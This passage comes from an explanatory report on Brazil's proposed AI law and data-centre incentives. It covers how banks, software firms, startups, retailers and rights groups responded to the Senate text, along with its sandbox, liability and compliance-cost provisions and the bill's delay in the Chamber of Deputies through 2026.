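A company that buys R$100 million of equipment would have to spend R$2 million on research. It could export all its computing capacity if it invested another R$10 million. In the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the capacity commitment falls from 10% to 8%, and the research commitment falls to R$1.6 million. These obligations are firmer than anything in article 59, but the capacity rule sets no price, so it does not guarantee that a Brazilian startup could afford the computing power.

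Redata also partly meets Gomes's objection to duty-free zones. It suspends import duty only on goods with no Brazilian equivalent, and its relief from the tax on industrial products excludes electronics made in the Manaus free-trade zone, which has its own incentives.

The environmental conditions are more open to dispute. In a November 2025 note on Redata, the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) listed the usual measures for a data centre as total energy consumption, energy efficiency, water efficiency and power source. BMA's list gives a figure only for water. The Chamber had accepted only clean or renewable energy, but the Senate changed this to "renewable or low-emission", which could allow natural gas. Senators treated this as a change of wording, so the bill did not have to return to the Chamber. The day after the vote, the energy minister publicly supported including gas.

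Redata still needed an exemption from some fiscal rules, so Congress passed another bill, PLP 74/2026, on 3 September. The exemption applies only if the lost revenue fits the year's fiscal target and appears in the annual budget. The energy ministry also has to decide which power sources qualify, and BMA found no deadline for that decision.

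## Did industry, startups and rights groups think the measures were enough?

Neither business nor the rights groups had a single view of Gomes's text. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis by Zanatta and Rielli (2024) for Data Privacy Brasil, reports that when Gomes presented the text to the committee on 5 December 2024, he named among its supporters Febraban (the federation of Brazilian banks), FIESP (the São Paulo industry federation), CNSaúde (which represents private health companies) and the "Coalition for Digital Rights". He was replying to critics who said the bill was hostile to business. But that same week ABES, the software companies' association, and 13 other associations signed an open letter against the text. Some of the signatories represented startups.

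### Banks in favour, software companies against

Febraban called the text "an adequate and viable alternative" that protected rights and encouraged technological development, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. Banks may have found the bill easier to accept than software companies did, because the central bank already regulates them and would supervise their AI too. A company that sells software to banks, hospitals and airlines could face several regulators. Zanatta and Rielli say that businesses in various industries had pushed for sector regulators to have this role because they did not want a powerful new agency.

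ABES acknowledged that the text had improved but said it still had structural problems that could harm investment in startups and data centres. It wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, banned uses and general-purpose models. By December, Gomes had partly met this demand by making the preliminary risk assessment optional for most systems. FIEMG, one of the state federations that make up the national confederation of industry (CNI), later told its members that low-risk systems would have few obligations. ABES and Gomes were therefore closer than the letter suggested, although people would still have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, whatever its risk level.

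ABES also called the text "even more prescriptive and restrictive" than the EU's AI Act. The sandbox rules support that view, since only the EU protects good-faith participants from fines. But the EU's penalties are harsher. It can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide revenue for a banned use, while Brazil's limit would be 2% of revenue in Brazil.

The signatories objected most strongly to the copyright rules, saying that paying for protected content and disclosing training datasets could make training commercial AI in Brazil unfeasible. The payment rule is a real cost, and a Brazilian developer might well train its models elsewhere. The disclosure rule is milder than they implied, because it requires only a published summary of the protected content and safeguards trade secrets. Payments must also take the developer's size into account, one of the few concessions to small firms outside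 the innovation chapter.

The CNI had pressed Gomes for changes throughout the year. Brasil de Fato partly blamed lobbying by the CNI and technology companies for an earlier failure to get the report through the committee. After the Senate vote, FIEMG's guide to the approved text was fairly accepting. It noted that people could contest a decision or ask for human review only if the system was high-risk, and that this might leave gaps in protection. But FIEMG thought the limit was justified because reviewing every automated decision would cost companies too much. It wanted clear rules that compromised neither innovation nor fundamental rights, and advised companies to start preparing.

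### The startups' case

Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, who founded the legal AI company Enter, told senators that regulation would "primarily harm AI startups". His best argument was that Enter depends on advanced models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and would be less competitive abroad if they hesitated to release models in Brazil. He argued that existing law was enough to punish bad actors, and that the bill should "wait patiently" (Costa-Ribeiro, 2025, *Enter's CEO speaks to Brazilian Senate about AI regulation*).

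Enter's account of the speech is from March 2025, but he probably gave it on 1 July 2024. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists him among that day's guests as the founder of Talisman IA, apparently the company's earlier name. The earlier date would explain why part of his criticism doesn't fit the text approved in December. He objected to a government commission reviewing AI models, which he called censorship, but under the approved text companies classify their own systems and write their own impact assessments. He was wrong to say that China had left its AI companies to build models freely under general law, because it had regulated public generative AI services since 2023.

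Fines worried startups too, though some of their advocates exaggerated the danger. In Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a digital-law specialist described a fine of R$50 million as a death sentence for a young startup. But fines are also limited to 2% of revenue, so a startup with revenue of R$10 million that isn't part of a larger group would risk at most R$200,000 per violation. Only a group with revenue of at least R$2.5 billion could face the full R$50 million.

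ABIACOM, an association for AI and e-commerce companies, spoke for firms that buy AI rather than build it. In an open letter to Congress, reported in E-Commerce Update's *Artificial Intelligence regulation project should harm SMEs and startups, according to ABIACOM*, it pointed out that most companies use AI through an API, a connection to a system that runs on another company's computers. These companies cannot see how the model works, so ABIACOM thought they could not explain its decisions in detail. It also feared that audits, risk assessments and reliability tests would cost small firms too much and leave the market to large multinationals.

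The bill addresses some of these concerns. Its transparency requirements depend on each company's role, and people have a right to an explanation only when a system is high-risk, so a shop with an ordinary customer-service chatbot would not have to provide one. A company that has to do an impact assessment may ask the developer for the information it needs, but that helps little if the developer is a large foreign company that sends a standard leaflet or cites trade secrets.

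### Does the sandbox help only a few?

The most common complaint about the innovation measures was that a sandbox helps a handful of firms, while duties and liability fall on everyone. A sandbox can indeed help only a few firms, because regulators have limited time and money, as ITS Rio had pointed out.

The lawyer in Jornal Empresas & Negócios counted about 1,400 Brazilian startups with AI as their core technology. She also cited a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and surveys in which 33% of European startups expected their own products to be. If Brazil's proportions were similar, 70 to 460 of these startups would have high-risk products. This range is rough because Brazil's list of high-risk uses is different. Still, even 70 trials would be a lot for regulators with no guaranteed budget.

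A sandbox would not help ABIACOM's retailers, however many places it had, because a shop that rents a finished chatbot has nothing to test. Small firms like these need simple duties and a clear rule on who pays when the tool goes wrong.

The complaint is less convincing about duties, because the heavy ones apply only to high-risk systems and to general-purpose and generative models. A startup that forecasts stock for pharmacies would probably avoid most of them. One that screens job applicants would have to meet all of them, regardless of its size, and might never get a sandbox place. The lawyer's main request, a separate regime for startups and small firms, would help the second startup far more than priority for a sandbox place.

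### Who pays when AI causes harm?

ABIACOM also said that articles 35 and 36 of the bill make developers and users of AI strictly and jointly liable. Strict liability means that a victim does not have to prove anyone was at fault, and joint liability means that the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. A small retailer could therefore have to pay for a defect in software it only rents.

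The articles do not create such a rule. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, quotes them in full:

- Article 35 leaves harm to consumers under the existing consumer code.
- Article 36 leaves other harm under the civil code and special laws. In choosing between liability rules, judges must consider how autonomous and risky the system is, and what kind of parties are involved.
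- Article 37 contains the rule on reversing the burden of proof, which applies outside sandboxes too.

ABIACOM was therefore wrong about the text, but the retailer's risk is real. Brazil's consumer code already makes businesses strictly liable for defective services in most cases, and jointly liable when several of them caused the harm. A shop whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice could have to pay compensation and then try to recover the money from the developer. Deleting articles 35 and 36 would not change that. To protect the shop, Congress would have to write an exception into consumer law, which would shift more of the risk to the customer.

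The bill could change liability more outside consumer cases. The civil code normally requires fault, but it imposes strict liability for activities that are dangerous by nature. Because article 36 directs judges to consider a system's risk, they may treat high-risk AI as dangerous by nature more often. FIEMG told its members to expect greater liability for high-risk systems, which is a fair prediction, though the bill doesn't impose it automatically.

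In its comments on the April draft, the consumer group Idec (2024) had asked for strict, joint liability for all AI systems, the regime that ABIACOM feared. It cited the technology's peculiarities and argued that companies know much more about it than consumers do, but Gomes did not adopt the proposal.

Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, thinks the approved text does too little for victims. The commission of jurists behind Pacheco's bill had tied liability to risk, with strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. She calls dropping that regime a step backwards. Her main concern is causation, because a victim often cannot show how a system reached a harmful decision or which company in the chain was decisive. She believes a general reference to older codes does not solve this. She wants courts to consider, among other things, how likely a system's design was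 to produce that kind of harm and how much each company contributed.

Article 37 makes proof easier, but it does not specify how courts should divide responsibility between a developer and a company that uses its system. That omission is bad for small firms as well as for victims. The jurists' rule would have been stricter for a startup with a high-risk product, but the startup would at least have known what it was liable for.

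### What would compliance cost?

In the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, the 4% to 5% that ITS Rio cited is a share of investment in high-risk AI, not of a company's whole budget or of spending on AI in general. For example, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that cost about €170,000 to develop. Checking compliance would cost another 2% to 5%.

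Rony Vainzof gave senators a figure of more than €400,000 for a small company. It is far higher mainly because it includes the cost of building and running a quality-management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control its products. Unlike a large manufacturer, a startup with six employees usually does not already have such a system, so the Commission's average probably understates what the startup would pay.

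The lawyer in Jornal Empresas & Negócios put the cost for smaller European companies at €50,000 to €500,000, citing sector surveys that she did not name. None of these numbers measures the cost of Gomes's text. The Commission estimated the effects of its own first proposal, and Brazil's impact assessments would depend on rules that regulators have not yet written.

### Rights groups: support with reservations

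Data Privacy Brasil wanted both houses to pass the text. Zanatta and Rielli welcomed the committee's agreement "very positively" and thought the text still protected fundamental rights. The organisation had contributed to the jurists' draft, so it had reason to want the basic structure to survive. Throughout 2024 it had also opposed the state's use of remote facial recognition, which the approved text allows in several kinds of criminal case.

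Zanatta and Rielli did not object to helping small firms. They wrote that risk-based regulation could be asymmetrical and favour small and innovative businesses, and they described the sandbox without criticism. Their complaints were about protections that Gomes had removed.

The Rights in Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede), a group of Brazilian digital rights organisations, had taken a similar view of the original bill. In its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), it argued that regulation would let AI serve innovation, education and science, and warned that without active responsibility AI would worsen structural discrimination. It is almost certainly the "Coalition for Digital Rights" on Gomes's list of supporters. But its support was guarded, and in late 2024 it was warning of amendments that would delete the copyright articles.

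Idec was much more negative. According to BNamericas, it thought the final version "drastically reduces" safeguards, and that each new draft removed more rights while big technology companies grew happier with the text. It particularly disliked the end of the compulsory preliminary assessment, because supervisors would have less chance to prevent harm. Industry had spent months requesting this change. Idec has the better argument about borderline cases, because a company that wrongly believes its system is low-risk may now never check, and regulators may not find out until somebody complains.

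### The other concessions of late 2024

Gomes made several concessions unrelated to sandboxes or incentives. On 28 November, at the CNI's request, he removed rules meant to limit mass layoffs, along with workers' right to participate in algorithmic impact assessments. The approved text has only guidelines in their place. According to Brasil de Fato, Gomes said the new version balanced fundamental rights with the conditions for technological development.

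Gomes refused business some concessions. He rejected Senator Marcos Rogério's proposals to delete the remaining worker protections, which Rogério thought bureaucratic, and the copyright chapter, which he considered too complex to settle in this bill. Senado Federal also records one amendment to delete the preliminary assessment and another to let sector regulators classify high-risk AI after a study of the likely effects. The approved text adopts neither.

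The last big dispute was over social media. Earlier drafts had classed algorithms that recommend content on a large scale as high-risk, but Gomes dropped them from the list. On 3 December the committee postponed its vote, and Congresso em Foco reported that Gomes gave government and opposition 48 hours to respond on two disputed points. He then cut passages on information integrity, meaning the public's access to reliable and accurate information, and the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote. Brasil de Fato attributed this to a deal between the two sides.

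Gomes defended the cuts as necessary to guarantee freedom of expression. He took social media algorithms off the high-risk list, and two other changes would make it hard for regulators to put them back. He removed risks to information integrity and to the democratic process from the criteria that regulators use to identify new high-risk systems. Under article 77, only a separate law may now regulate online content where free expression is at stake, including AI that moderates or recommends posts. Gomes also deleted a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to rights and the environment before a commercial launch.

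These changes probably mattered more to large companies than the innovation chapter did. The CNI lobbied over layoffs, platforms had an interest in article 77, and ABES concentrated on the law's scope and on copyright. An established company gains little from priority in a sandbox, but removing a duty saves it money every year. The evidence is indirect, since companies seldom say which concession won their support, and Febraban did mention the bill's encouragement of technology. Startups gained less from the late changes, because few were planning mass layoffs and the changes for social networks didn't help a firm that, for example, screens CVs.

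### In the Chamber, 2025 and 2026

The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of Paraíba as rapporteur. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled public hearings from June to September, with panels that would mix different views. Regional and international seminars began on 10 October, according to a study of the hearings by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The organisation also sent the committee's advisers proposals for better legal drafting on good practice, the SIA and the role of government.

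Any change by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate for a final decision. This gives senators a good deal of influence, and it was one reason for the delay in 2026. On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described this as a regulatory vacuum for companies. Companies still had to follow the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign.

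Costa-Ribeiro had asked the Senate to wait, and the Chamber did. But the delay also postponed the sandbox duty and the priority for small firms, and companies still did not know which rules to plan for. Jornal Empresas & Negócios mentioned a companion bill from the federal government, also before the Chamber, to create the SIA, the system of regulators needed to coordinate the sandboxes.

In June, Ribeiro argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests rules that can change with the technology, which industry had wanted since the Senate debates. Two weeks later, he asked Congress to prioritise data-centre incentives but refused to put them in the AI bill, according to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026). He had been the Chamber's rapporteur for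 the data-centre tax bill, so he knew those incentives already had a separate legislative route.

On 27 November 2026, Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reported that the deputy, Ribeiro, favoured looser obligations for AI and had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a trip paid for with public money. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the deputy of hollowing out AI regulation. He made the accusation during a fight over the "PL das Big Techs", a separate competition bill for digital platforms, and did not point to any clause of the AI bill.

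Ribeiro does not appear to have published a draft by then, so nobody outside the negotiations could check the charge against a text, or tell whether he would keep Gomes's sandbox, fund it, or give startups the separate regime they wanted. If he simply loosened duties for every company, small firms would save money, but so would their largest competitors.
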